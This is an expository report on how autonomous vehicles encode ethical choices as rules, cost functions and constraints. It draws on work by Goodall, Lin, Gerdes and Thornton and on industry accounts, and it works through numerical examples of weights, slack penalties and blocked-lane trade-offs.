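# Rule-based ethics for autonomous vehicles: why engineers favour it and where rules resist translation into code

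## How a driverless car comes to make ethical decisions

An autonomous vehicle, or driverless car, is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. Rule-based ethics for such vehicles means trying to state explicitly, in advance, how the car should act when people's safety is at stake, either as rules it must follow or as a quantity it must optimise. The subject is young: when the transport researcher Noah Goodall wrote *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), he knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash. Driverless taxis are now a common sight in several American cities, and Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

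### From sensors to steering

Driving software traditionally works in stages, which Hu (2025) lists as sensors, perception, tracking, prediction and planning in *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning*, an engineer's account from the robotaxi company Motional. Cameras pick up colour, signs and signals; lidar measures distance with laser pulses; and radar measures distance and speed by radio. Perception software turns these readings into objects (a cyclist, a parked van, a lane line), and tracking follows each object from one moment to the next. Prediction estimates where each object is likely to go over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed for those seconds, and a controller converts the choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

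The choice that matters for ethics happens in the planner, which often has two levels. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey, describes a behaviour planner that picks a manoeuvre, such as a change to the left lane, and a motion planner that computes the exact trajectory, or path through space and time. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes how this works at Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks. The software proposes many possible behaviours, scores each one, starts on the highest-scoring one, and repeats the process many times a second as new sensor data arrive. Whatever raises or lowers a score therefore shapes what the vehicle does. If half a metre more room for a cyclist adds less to the score than a smooth ride for the passenger, the cyclist gets less room, even if nobody on the engineering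 team thought of the setting as a moral one.

The planner also has to work from uncertain estimates. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) imagines a car that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Together, these imply a 63% chance of a person in the car's path and a 2% chance of a vehicle alongside, so most people would probably want the car to change lanes. If the two probabilities were closer, they would not be enough to decide the matter. Someone would also have to judge how bad hitting a pedestrian is compared with hitting a car, which sensors cannot measure.

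### Ethics in ordinary driving

Most of these comparisons take place when no crash is imminent. A car that comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road has three options. It can squeeze past within its lane, which leaves the cyclist little room. It can cross the centreline, which protects the cyclist but exposes the car's passengers and any oncoming driver to a small risk of a head-on collision. Or it can wait, which delays everyone. Goodall uses crossing the centreline to give a cyclist room as one of his examples in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), where he argues that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics. By this broad test, a car also makes ethical choices when it sets its position within the lane, its distance from a pedestrian and its gap to the vehicle in front.

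Goodall argues that drivers' feelings are a poor guide to whether they are making moral decisions. The test might otherwise seem too broad, since it covers things people do all day without feeling that they are making such decisions. A driver who swerves a little to avoid a jaywalker has accepted some danger for the sake of someone to whom she owed no legal duty, whether or not she had time to think about it.

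Scale seems to me a weaker consideration for one driver than for a fleet.

A driver who habitually passes close affects a handful of cyclists, but the same setting in software applies to every car that runs it. Goodall points out that any imbalance in crash risk will then lead to actual crashes. Suppose a setting adds one crash per ten million miles. No driver would notice that in a lifetime, but over Waymo's 200 million miles it would add 20 crashes, all involving the same kind of road user. Many routine choices are still easy, since giving a cyclist a wide berth when the oncoming lane is empty takes no room from anyone else. The choice becomes difficult when giving one person more room means giving another less.

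### Why a faultless car can still crash

Better engineering will prevent many crashes, but it cannot prevent all of them. In Goodall's example, an automated car with perfect sensors and almost no reaction time is stopped at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on every side, when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car may be able to soften the impact, but it has nowhere to go and cannot avoid a collision. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning a state from which every possible trajectory eventually leads to a collision.

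A robot among predictable objects can check its planned path to make sure it avoids a collision. A car on a public road has no such guarantee, because nobody can say for certain what every nearby road user will do in the time it needs to stop. Goodall's chapter puts that time, at 100 km/h, at about three seconds for a passenger car and about eight for a loaded tractor-trailer. The car also cannot treat every threatening movement as a real threat. Some drivers approach a stopped queue at high speed and move into a turning lane at the last moment, which looks identical on sensor data to the start of a rear-end crash, and a car that swerved to avoid all of them would itself be dangerous. The software therefore relies on a model of how others will probably behave, and a crash can follow when someone departs from it. Removing human drivers would not end the problem, because animals, pedestrians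 and cyclists would remain. Goodall cites 256,000 crashes with wildlife in the United States in 2000 alone.

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) changes the stopped-car case by giving the car a way out. The car is waiting at an intersection while children cross in front of it, and a pickup truck is about to hit it from behind. The crash would give the occupant whiplash at worst. The car is programmed to avoid a rear-end collision if it can do so safely, so it turns right, and the truck continues into the children. The instruction was sensible for nearly every rear-end collision, but the programmer had not thought of this case.

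Lin accepts that a human driver might have made the same move. But the driver would have acted on reflex, in a second or two, and people are forgiving about reflexes. The car acts on logic that programmers wrote "months or years ago", as Goodall puts it, with time to think and colleagues to consult. Lin concludes that a programmer who foresaw the deaths could face a charge of something like premeditated homicide, and one who did not could face a charge of gross negligence. That seems too stark, since it leaves out the programmer who knew that any setting would sometimes do harm and picked the least harmful one. Lin is still right that choices made in advance need a justification that reflexes do not. Handing control back to a person does not solve the problem, because in some simulator experiments drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain their grasp of the situation.

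### Rules, results and learned behaviour

Anyone who writes the logic for a driverless car's ethical decisions needs some view of what makes an action right. Two families of ethical theory come up often in work on these cars.

Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best results. In Lin's example, a car is carrying one person along a narrow cliff road when a school bus with 28 children comes round the bend, partly in the car's lane. If the car brakes and hits the bus, 30 people are at risk, counting the bus driver and the car's occupant. If each has a one-in-three chance of dying, the expected toll is ten deaths. Driving off the cliff means one certain death, so a consequentialist car drives off the cliff. If the bus were instead a car carrying five people, and each person's chance of dying were one in ten, the expected toll of a collision would be 0.6 deaths, and the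 car should stay on the road.

Deontology holds that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results. Lin illustrates this too, with a case in which a person driving manually is about to run over five pedestrians. The car's crash-avoidance system could take control and swerve, but it would then hit one pedestrian who had been in no danger. A car following the rule "never steer into someone who would otherwise be unharmed" would not swerve, even to save fifty people. The rule is based on the view that killing is worse than letting die. Lin considers both swerving and not swerving defensible.

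Goodall groups lists of prohibitions and formulas for minimising harm together as "rational" approaches, because in both, people directly instruct the system how to behave. This report calls both rule-based, since engineers write them down beforehand. Goodall thinks they appeal to engineers because computers are good at following rules and maximising functions.

The alternative is to let software learn from examples. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, compare this to training a dog. Nobody can wire a dog's brain by hand to respond to "sit", so the trainer sets up situations in which the dog sits, and rewards it. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples of good and bad outputs, and the learning algorithm produces the procedure that connects inputs to outputs. An early research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University learned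 to steer this way after watching a human driver for two minutes. One vehicle can use both methods. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, explains that Aurora's engineers code the duty to stop at red lights as an invariant, a condition that must always hold. The trucks learn subtler judgements from expert drivers, such as whether a car slowing slightly in the next lane is making room for them.

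Programmers who train a car on examples instead of writing rules for it still make an ethical choice when they select the examples. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about the training data. One wants to include many unavoidable crashes, so that the car learns to do the right thing in them. The other wants none, because those examples might make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes overall. Either choice will partly determine what the car does in a crash.

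Goodall drew three conclusions in 2014: automated vehicles will almost certainly crash, some of their decisions before a crash will have a moral component, and there is no obvious way to encode human morals in software effectively. Experience since then fits the claim about crashes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but some still occur. The claim about encoding morals is the contentious one, though it leaves open the possibility of a solution. Goodall proposed beginning with written rules on widely agreed points, such as that injury is preferable to death, and later adding machine learning that operates inside those rules.

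Developers have since arrived at a broadly similar division of labour, though with learning in the larger role. In Waymo's cars, a learned model predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then verifies, according to the company's 2025 account. In 2026, Waymo wrote that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, but it also described the layer as AI-based, so the layer is not simply a list of hand-written rules. The company's head of onboard software defended the arrangement in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that even the best AI models still hallucinate and a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo has a commercial reason to make this argument, because its rivals rely more on single learned systems. NVIDIA, whose software runs in the new Mercedes-Benz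 CLA, likewise uses a learned system for the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" as a guardrail, although that car offers only driver assistance and a person must keep watching the road. Motional began to move away from a rule-based architecture in 2024, according to its parent company, Hyundai Motor Group. One reason, according to Hu, is that as engineers add rules, the rules conflict and interact in unforeseen ways, and the planner becomes harder to debug and to extend to new places.

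## Why engineers favour rules and cost functions

Developers have handed much of the driving to learned software, but several keep explicit checks around it, and there is still a serious case for writing down a car's ethics in advance. Goodall calls direct instruction the "instinct for engineers". The case for following that instinct has five premises:

1. Computers follow rules and maximise functions easily.
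2. Control engineering already works with objectives and limits, so ethics needs no new machinery.
3. People can inspect, debate and correct a written rule.
4. Engineers can test a written rule before release, or even prove that the software obeys it.
5. Written rules let a maker show a court or regulator what instructions the car had.

The premises are largely independent, so someone who rejects two of them could still favour rules because of the other three.

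### Rules are easy to compute

A computer can check a speed against a limit, or find the lowest of a thousand scores, long before a person would notice a hazard. This matters because a planner picks a new trajectory many times a second. But the fact that an instruction is easy to compute is not evidence that it is good. For example, a rule that the car must always hit whoever is furthest to the left would be among the easiest to program.

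Goodall illustrates the problem with Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. A car that applied this law literally could not brake hard to avoid a crash, because hard braking can give the occupants whiplash. It might not drive at all, since joining traffic carries some risk of injuring someone. Human readers use common sense to fill in the exceptions. Programmers could write them in one by one, but freak accidents and new road designs would keep requiring more, and someone would have to decide what was right in each case.

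Ease of computation can also bias the choice of principles. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, interviewed twelve researchers from fields such as philosophy, AI and cognitive science. Ten doubted that anyone could code ethics in full, mainly because so much depends on context. Four warned that developers would focus on the principles they could program. One complained that everybody thinks first of utilitarianism, the consequentialist theory that adds up benefits and harms, because it is easy to quantify.

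Defenders of rules can treat computability as a minimum requirement because a principle that nobody can turn into a calculation cannot steer a car. A trained neural network also meets this requirement, so ease of computation gives engineers little reason to prefer written rules to learning.

### Control engineers already have the tools

A cruise control has a target speed and limits on how hard it may accelerate. Autonomous vehicle planners work in a similar way on a larger scale. Many combine a cost function with hard constraints. The cost function is a formula that gives each trajectory a number, with lower numbers preferred, and the constraints are limits that no trajectory may break. An engineer who wants the car to leave cyclists more room can add a term to the cost function or set a minimum distance as a constraint, without needing a new kind of software.

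The hard part is deciding what to put into the formula. In a published roundtable, *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers said that engineers and managers learn methods for maximising utility without learning to think carefully about how they define it. They usually define it in simple terms such as dollars. The value of public trust is hard to fit into the calculation, so they are tempted to leave it out. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, said that a company that manages only its financial risk can end up favouring a cheaper design if a safer one costs more than settling the lawsuits over a few deaths. His example was the Ford Pinto, a car notorious for fuel tank fires.

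The mathematics does not require engineers to leave out trust or to price a death at the cost of a settlement. The same optimiser would give a better answer with a better-chosen list of costs. The premise is therefore right about the optimisation method, but it does not follow that ethics needs nothing new. Control engineering provides a way to minimise a cost once someone has defined it, and in ethics most of the difficulty is in defining it.

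### People can read and correct a written rule

William Widen, a law professor at the same roundtable, thought he could describe the rule-based part of a car to buyers more accurately than the rest. He also proposed three rules. The car should obey all traffic laws. It may break one only when necessary to avoid an accident and when doing so puts no human at risk. Within those limits, it should reduce collisions as far as possible. Koopman objected that such rules get messy in practice, and asked about a driver who crosses the centre line of an empty road to give more room to someone changing a tyre. Widen's rules seem to forbid this unless an accident is imminent.

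The exchange exposed a weakness in Widen's rules, but it also shows that written rules are easy to inspect. He stated them in three sentences, and without running any software Koopman could name a case that they handle poorly. Nobody can inspect a neural network this way by reading the numbers inside it. Goodall worried that makers have a commercial reason to protect their own passengers first. A maker could hide that preference in a complicated network, and outsiders would discover it only by analysing crash trends over a long period.

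But a readable rule may depend on opaque software. "Give way to pedestrians" has an effect only if the perception software detects a pedestrian. Koopman described a commonly used vision system that had trouble with people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. In long stretches of video with a little visual noise, the system missed them completely, although they were obvious to a human viewer. Checking the rule would not have revealed this failure.

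Cost functions are harder to interpret than rules, because a reader can see the weight that multiplies an item without understanding its effect. Suppose a manufacturer publishes a weight of 5 for space around cyclists and 2 for passenger comfort. Nobody could tell from these numbers alone whether the car will pass a cyclist at one metre or two, because that also depends on the units and on every other item in the sum.

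Outsiders could still run the published function on test cases and see how much room the car would leave. Separate components also help investigators find a fault. If the car's records show that the software had identified the cyclist and the car still passed too close, they should look at the weights; if the records show no cyclist, they should look at perception. This is an advantage over a single network that turns images directly into steering. The advantage shrinks as the rulebook grows, though, since engineers at Motional found that their own rules interacted in ways they had not foreseen, and an outside reader would presumably foresee even less.

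### Written rules give testers something to check

Safety engineers traditionally follow a V-shaped process. They design software from the top down, starting with what the system must do, then test from the bottom up to confirm that it does. According to Koopman, machine learning breaks this process because the designers' intentions are implicit in what the system learns, so testers can't easily tell whether they have run the right tests. Marilyn Wolf, a computer engineer at the roundtable, raised a related problem. Conventional control systems behave continuously, so engineers can infer how they will behave between tested cases. In a modern learned system, a very small change in the input can produce a completely different output.

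A rule such as "stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front" gives testers a clear standard. If engineers state it in formal logic, they may also be able to prove that the planner never breaks it. However, the proof covers a model of the road, which can differ from the real one.

Intel's driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, show both the attraction and the difficulty of a rule-based approach. Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, quote documents stating that a car following these rules will never initiate a dangerous situation. Intel adds that the car will always brake in time for a pedestrian, unless the pedestrian is running "super-humanly fast". This promise assumes that pedestrians do not exceed a certain speed. It must also assume that the car has detected the pedestrian and that the brakes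 work as well on the actual road surface as in the model.

Stated assumptions are still better than hidden ones because people can check them. Researchers can measure how fast children run and how far a car slides on wet leaves. After a crash, investigators can ask which assumption failed. So although a proof cannot establish that the car is safe, it can rule out the possibility that the planner breaks its own rules and make other kinds of error easier to look for.

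### Rules leave a record for courts and regulators

Car makers have reason to worry about liability. Martinho and colleagues report that Nissan warned investors that manufacturers' responsibility might come into question as autonomous driving spreads and fewer people drive. BMW called for a "black box" to store the data needed to divide responsibility between human and machine. Intel argued that investigating a crash could take months and proposed setting clear rules for fault in advance, based on a mathematical model. Martinho and colleagues conclude that companies favour designs with the lowest liability risk and rely on rules and regulations, quick investigations and collision avoidance.

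A carmaker that writes its rules to limit its legal liability may choose the wrong rules. Martinho and colleagues describe a dilemma from the legal literature in which a car can swerve and kill fewer people, or continue and kill more. The maker may owe punitive damages if the car swerves, because it deliberately targeted the people it hit, but owes only compensation if the car continues. They think this oversimplifies the law, but a conflict between limiting liability and saving lives is plausible. A car could also follow every rule about who is to blame for a crash and still leave cyclists less room than a considerate driver would.

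A regulator could at least read such a rule and forbid it. With a learned system, the maker might truthfully say that nobody had decided how much room cyclists should get. A written record is therefore more clearly valuable to the public than to the company, since lawyers may quote the company's own rules against it in court. This is a stronger reason to require written rules than to expect makers to volunteer them.

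### The lesson of machine translation

In 2014, Goodall gave the main argument for the rival view, using an analogy with translation software. For years, programmers built this software from rules written by experts, expecting that anyone with enough time could set out a language's rules in full. Programs that learned from examples instead of formal rules then did much better. Goodall thought ethics might be similar, because people often recognise a right or wrong act without being able to state the principle behind it.

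The analogy is persuasive about the limits of hand-written rules, but less so about what should replace them in ethics. A translation program learns from people who were trying to translate correctly, whereas recordings of traffic show what drivers do, which is often not what they think drivers should do. Software would learn self-preservation from the driver in Goodall's own example, who might push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision.

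Goodall therefore proposed combining the two methods in three phases:

- **Agreed rules.** Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would openly agree on principles such as preferring property damage to injury and giving vulnerable road users the most protection. A safety metric would decide between options that the rules rank equally, such as two that lead to similar injuries. Goodall suggested that its designers could start from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine. If the rules conflicted or did not cover a case, the car would brake and try to evade.
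- **Learning inside the rules.** A neural network would train on simulated and recorded crashes and near-crashes. People would score each possible action as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash. The agreed rules would stay in force as boundaries, and the network would handle the cases they did not cover.
- **Explanations in plain language.** Other software would extract approximate rules from the network and put them into words, so that engineers could find out why a car had misbehaved and correct it.

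He compared the plan to bringing up a child, whose parents enforce limits while the child's moral understanding develops.

Waymo and Aurora have built something that resembles the middle of Goodall's plan, with fixed checks around learned driving. But these checks mostly concern physical limits and traffic law, and the companies did not wait for ethicists and lawyers to agree on a public list of principles. Waymo also uses a neural network for ordinary driving, whereas Goodall wanted one only for the hard cases that the rules left unresolved.

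Wolf discussed a proposal from the US aviation regulator to wrap learned components in a control loop that restricts what they can do. She doubted that this would remove the safety problems. If a learned system banged an aircraft's joystick randomly between its four corners, she suggested, the outer loop might not be able to compensate.

### A driving model trained on the Highway Code

Engineers can also use rules to train a network, not only to check its output. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues did this with parts of the United Kingdom's Highway Code in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026). Their neural network takes a camera image, a navigation instruction, and readings such as the vehicle's speed, and produces throttle and steering commands.

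The researchers first trained the network to imitate about 20,000 images' worth of driving recorded in the simulator CARLA, then refined it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network towards actions that earn a higher reward. For each scene, the network proposed four actions. A simple model of the car's motion projected each one a short time ahead, and a logic program checked the result against three rules, which covered speed suited to the conditions, a safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists at certain junctions and crossings. An action scored +1 for each applicable rule the car satisfied and −1 for each it did not. The reward was the average of these scores plus a small bonus for satisfied rules, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded action.

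On about 3,600 images held back for testing, the best version raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. Compliance with some rules improved much more. The network had failed the giving-way check every time it applied after imitation alone, but passed it every time after the rule-based training. On icy roads, its compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. Following distance remained weak, improving by only about two to four percentage points. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging a gap that keeps changing as other traffic moves.

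These results support using written rules as a test. A network that never slowed for pedestrians with priority scored above 90% overall, and only a separate check for that duty exposed the failure. The results give less support to treating rules as a complete description of driving. The "expert" that the network imitated was itself a hand-written program, and Dagda and colleagues note that its driving did not always comply with the traffic rules.

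The pass rates also depend on what the checks count as a pass. A second neural network, which stayed fixed during training, examined each image for conditions such as a wet road or a waiting pedestrian. If it missed the pedestrian, the checker would not apply the giving-way rule and would record no violation. When the rule did apply, the car passed if it began to slow as required, even if a collision would have followed. Dagda and colleagues also had to choose the numbers. They turned the Highway Code's advice to adapt speed to the conditions into the lowest of four limits, for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. All the tests used recorded simulator scenes, so the network never drove a whole route.

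The network also writes a short account of the scene and of what the car should do, similar to the plain-language explanation that Goodall wanted. But the design does not ensure that this account gives the real reason for the car's action. One part of the network produces the account and another produces the driving commands, and the network learned to write the accounts from text that the researchers had generated automatically.

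### What engineers and companies have said

Goodall's remark about engineers' instincts and Kuipers's about their education are informed impressions, and neither cites a survey. There is little direct evidence. For *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) emailed a survey to 40 autonomous-driving companies and received nine responses, seven of them complete. The respondents were fairly neutral about AI ethics and said it came up more in the later stages of development. They also wanted more detail, precise instructions and examples from the researchers' ethics tool. These requests are consistent with a preference for explicit rules, but nine responses are too few to generalise to the industry.

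Poszler's interviews give some reason to doubt that engineers want their ethics in the form of rules. Eight of her twelve experts said that companies showed little demand for formalised ethics, or resisted it. One recalled practitioners who welcomed ethical advice until it became a framework with steps to follow, and then objected that they wanted to be "free" and creative. This evidence is second-hand, and it concerns rules for designers more than rules for cars.

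Company documents offer broader evidence, but only of official positions. Martinho and colleagues examined 86 reports from 29 of the companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles in California. Safety and cybersecurity came up in more companies' reports than any other ethical issue, while no company addressed fairness or non-discrimination. The companies consistently favoured technical solutions. They write such reports for investors, customers and regulators, so the reports may be weak evidence of what engineers think or discuss at work.

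None of these studies asked engineers whether they would rather write a car's ethics as rules or train the car on examples. The claim that engineers favour rules therefore rests mostly on what observers say about them and on the checks companies have built.

### Whether crash dilemmas are the right question

The gap between companies and academics is better documented for the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Martinho and colleagues found references to it in more than half of 238 academic articles on the ethics of autonomous vehicles, but found no such dilemma in the company reports. The closest was Nuro's statement that its delivery vehicles, which carry no people, could put human safety ahead of their cargo.

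Several academics in engineering agree with the companies' priorities. Holstein (2018), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*, calls the trolley framing "grossly misleading" and wants people to focus on complex, real engineering problems. Koopman thinks the framing has distracted people from more urgent questions, such as how companies decide that a car is ready for the road. Kuipers argues that a good driver avoids the dilemma earlier, by slowing down on a narrow street where someone might step out.

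The philosophers Basl and Behrends also think that trolley cases mislead designers, but they reject some of the usual reasons. Critics often object that the outcomes in trolley cases are certain and that nobody in them is legally liable. Basl and Behrends reply that anyone can write a case in which the switch has an 80% chance of working, or in which the person who pulls it is liable.

For their own objection, they return to the two programmers who disagree about including unavoidable crashes in the training data. Suppose a trolley case confirms the programmers' shared belief that they should save as many lives as possible, which seems to imply that they should train the car to hit one person instead of five. If including the crash examples would cost more lives than it saved, the same principle requires them to leave those examples out, even if the resulting car would, in some very rare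 case, veer into the five. The programmers can regret this and still have applied the principle correctly, because their decision covered everything the car will do on the road.

The argument depends on whether training for crashes makes ordinary driving worse, which Basl and Behrends assume for the sake of the example. It also applies differently to rules and cost functions. If the software can reliably recognise when a crash is unavoidable, an engineer can write a rule that applies only then and leaves ordinary driving unchanged. A weight in a cost function is harder to confine to crashes. Raising the weight on hitting pedestrians to get the right result in a rare crash may also change how the car drives past every pedestrian on an ordinary street.

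## Costs and constraints: turning trade-offs and duties into mathematics

Because weights and rules affect a car's driving so differently, engineers have to decide which form an ethical principle should take. To guide that decision, the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, match consequentialism to the cost function in a standard control problem and deontology to the constraints.

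### A cost function for steering

Their method comes from optimal control, which engineers first developed for rockets. For a car that should follow a path without jerking the wheel, Gerdes and Thornton use this cost function:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

J is the total cost of a trajectory. The software evaluates the trajectory at a series of moments over the next few seconds, and e(i) is the distance between the car and its desired path at moment i. δ is the steering angle, and the second sum adds up its changes from each moment to the next. C₁ and C₂ are the weights. Because the function squares the path error, being 40 cm off the path adds four times as much to J as being 20 cm off.

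Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is 0.4 metres off its path and can return in two ways. A sharp correction leaves errors of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0 metres at four successive moments and needs 6 degrees of steering change. A gentle correction leaves errors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres but needs only 2 degrees. The squared errors add up to 0.20 for the sharp correction and 0.30 for the gentle one. If C₁, the weight on squared error, is 100 and C₂, the weight on steering change, is 1, the sharp correction has a cost of 26 and the gentle one 32, so the car turns sharply. If an engineer raises C₂ to 5, the sharp correction has a cost of 50 and the gentle one 40, so the car returns gently.

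Engineers can add an ethical trade-off, such as giving cyclists more room at the expense of a smooth ride, to the formula as another weighted term. The weights then determine how much smoothness the car gives up for extra space. Gerdes and Thornton compare this to act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results, because the car looks for the best available result every time it recalculates. They add that the weights could reflect a vehicle's role. An automated taxi might put more weight on passengers' comfort, and an automated ambulance might keep further away from pedestrians.

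Whether a car that uses a cost function is consequentialist depends on what the function measures. Path error and steering change are not measures of anyone's welfare, and the function can include anything an engineer can count, including broken traffic rules. Gerdes and Thornton note that a function counting only the occupants' safety might put little weight on pedestrians, since hitting a pedestrian usually hurts the occupants less than hitting another car. A function that counted everyone's injuries would have to predict them, which is much harder.

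### Turning a duty into a constraint

Gerdes and Thornton think avoiding a collision with a pedestrian should not be traded off against smooth steering. They express it as a constraint, so the planner looks for the lowest J only among trajectories that hit nobody. Physical limits work the same way, so the planner cannot choose a trajectory that needs more braking than the car has. An engineer can also encode a double yellow line as a boundary that the chosen trajectory cannot cross.

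Gerdes and Thornton have two objections to the seemingly simpler approach of keeping everything in the cost function and giving collisions an enormous weight. One is numerical. When some costs are many orders of magnitude larger than others, the problem can become poorly conditioned, so small changes in the input produce large changes in the answer. Suppose a collision costs a million and the most violent steering costs 10. If the estimated probability of a collision rises by just 1 in 100,000, the expected cost rises by 10, as much as the most violent steering. Sensor estimates can easily vary by that much between moments, so the car might swerve in response to noise. Gerdes and Thornton compare this to Pascal's wager, in which the penalty for wrongly disbelieving in God outweighs every other consideration.

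They also object that a weight misrepresents the real priority. Even a weight of a million on avoiding collisions implies that enough smooth steering would justify one, which nobody who believes in the duty to avoid collisions accepts.

### When no trajectory satisfies every constraint

Constraints can conflict. A planning problem is infeasible when no available combination of steering, braking and acceleration satisfies all of them. This can happen in ordinary traffic. *DRIVE* (2025) tests a planner on recorded traffic. In one example, the car had to stay at least 10 metres from the vehicle ahead. The gap stayed below 10 metres for some time, and the optimiser found no solution, even though the car was within its physical limits. Every constraint that engineers add makes infeasibility more likely, and a moving car still has to do something when it occurs.

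The usual remedy is to make some constraints soft by adding a slack variable. Let y be the distance in metres by which the car crosses a lane line. A hard constraint requires y ≤ 0. A soft constraint requires only y ≤ s, where the slack s is zero or more, and adds a penalty of ρs to the cost function. A car that goes 0.8 metres over the line incurs a penalty of 0.8ρ, while one that stays in its lane incurs none. If ρ is very large, breaking the constraint adds a very large penalty, but the optimiser can always return a trajectory.

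Gerdes and Thornton rank constraints by giving them different penalties. The car follows all its rules while it can, and in a dilemma it breaks the ones with the lowest penalties. Gerdes and Thornton describe this as a hybrid of the two ethical theories, since it combines duties with a comparison of costs.

How firmly a soft constraint holds depends on the shape of its penalty as well as its size. Suppose each metre over the line lowers the rest of the cost function by b. With the penalty above, the net cost of going s metres over is ρs − bs, which is lowest at s = 0 whenever ρ is greater than b. The car therefore stays in its lane unless it has no choice. If the engineer squares the slack instead, the net cost is ρs² − bs, which is lowest at s = b/(2ρ). That is above zero however large ρ is, so a small violation always lowers the net cost. With b at 10 and ρ at 1,000, the car drifts a negligible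 5 millimetres over the line.

### A blocked lane

Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a straight two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. The car could stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder.

When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there. That may be the safest choice for the car alone, but its passengers get nowhere, and the car and the obstacle block the lane for everyone behind. When the boundaries were soft, the car could pass on whichever side had the lower cost. Engineers can vary these costs along the road. In a passing zone, they can set a low cost for crossing to the left, while a constraint against collisions ensures that the car crosses only when there is no oncoming traffic. Where the car cannot see far enough ahead, they can keep that cost high and let the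 car use the shoulder instead.

The cost of crossing the line determines how long a delay the car will accept. Suppose each second of delay costs 1, crossing the line costs 100, and nothing else matters. The car crosses if it expects to wait more than 100 seconds. If crossing costs 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

| Cost of crossing the line | Queue that clears in 40 seconds | Van that leaves in 5 minutes | Abandoned car |
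| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Waits | Crosses | Crosses |
| 1,000 | Waits | Waits | Crosses |
| Hard constraint | Waits | Waits | Waits indefinitely |

Somebody chose the weight, which sets how much of people's time a traffic rule is worth. Official figures give a rough idea of what that choice implies. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, reported that the US Department of Transportation valued personal travel time at $26.44 an hour and recommended spending $9.1 million to prevent one death. At those rates, saving one person 100 seconds is worth about 73 cents, the same as avoiding a 1 in 12 million chance of a death. If the line exists only to prevent deaths, an engineer who sets the cost of crossing it at 100 is treating the crossing as carrying about that risk.

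The example leaves out the limit on how far ahead planners look, which is generally only about ten seconds, according to *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022). A planner that counted delay only over those ten seconds would never count more than 10, so it would wait forever at either setting. Another part of the software has to estimate the whole wait, which requires telling a parked van from one in a queue.

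### Collisions in place of harm

For collisions, Gerdes and Thornton propose three rules in the style of Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break the first or second rule.

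Asimov's first law forbids harm, but these rules mention only collisions. To avoid harm, a car would have to predict injuries, which depend on details such as a person's posture that sensors may miss. To follow the three rules, it only has to classify objects, which Gerdes and Thornton thought perception software could already do in 2016, with some mistakes. The change also narrows the car's responsibility. It must not start a collision, but it need not sacrifice itself to protect someone in a crash that would not otherwise have involved it.

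The disadvantage is that the rules ignore how severe a collision is. Gerdes and Thornton accept that a car might cause serious property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury, and they think society might tolerate this in return for a clear respect for human life. Goodall describes a case that is harder to accept, in which a pedestrian appears in a two-lane tunnel, too close for the car to stop, and a car programmed to avoid pedestrians at all costs swerves into the path of a bus full of passengers. The three rules give the same result because they class the bus as a vehicle, regardless of its passengers.

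D'Amato and colleagues, who include Gerdes, handle the tunnel differently. Their planner keeps a minimum distance, which they call the duty-of-care envelope, from every other road user. When it cannot meet all its requirements, it gives up ride comfort first, then the distance from whoever is involved in the emergency, and then, if a collision is imminent and there is no other way to avoid it, compliance with the traffic code. It never gives up the distance from road users who are not involved. If a pedestrian steps out on an otherwise empty road, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid them. If a vehicle such as a bus is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane, which keeps the bus passengers safe, and brakes as hard as it can, even if it will still hit the pedestrian.

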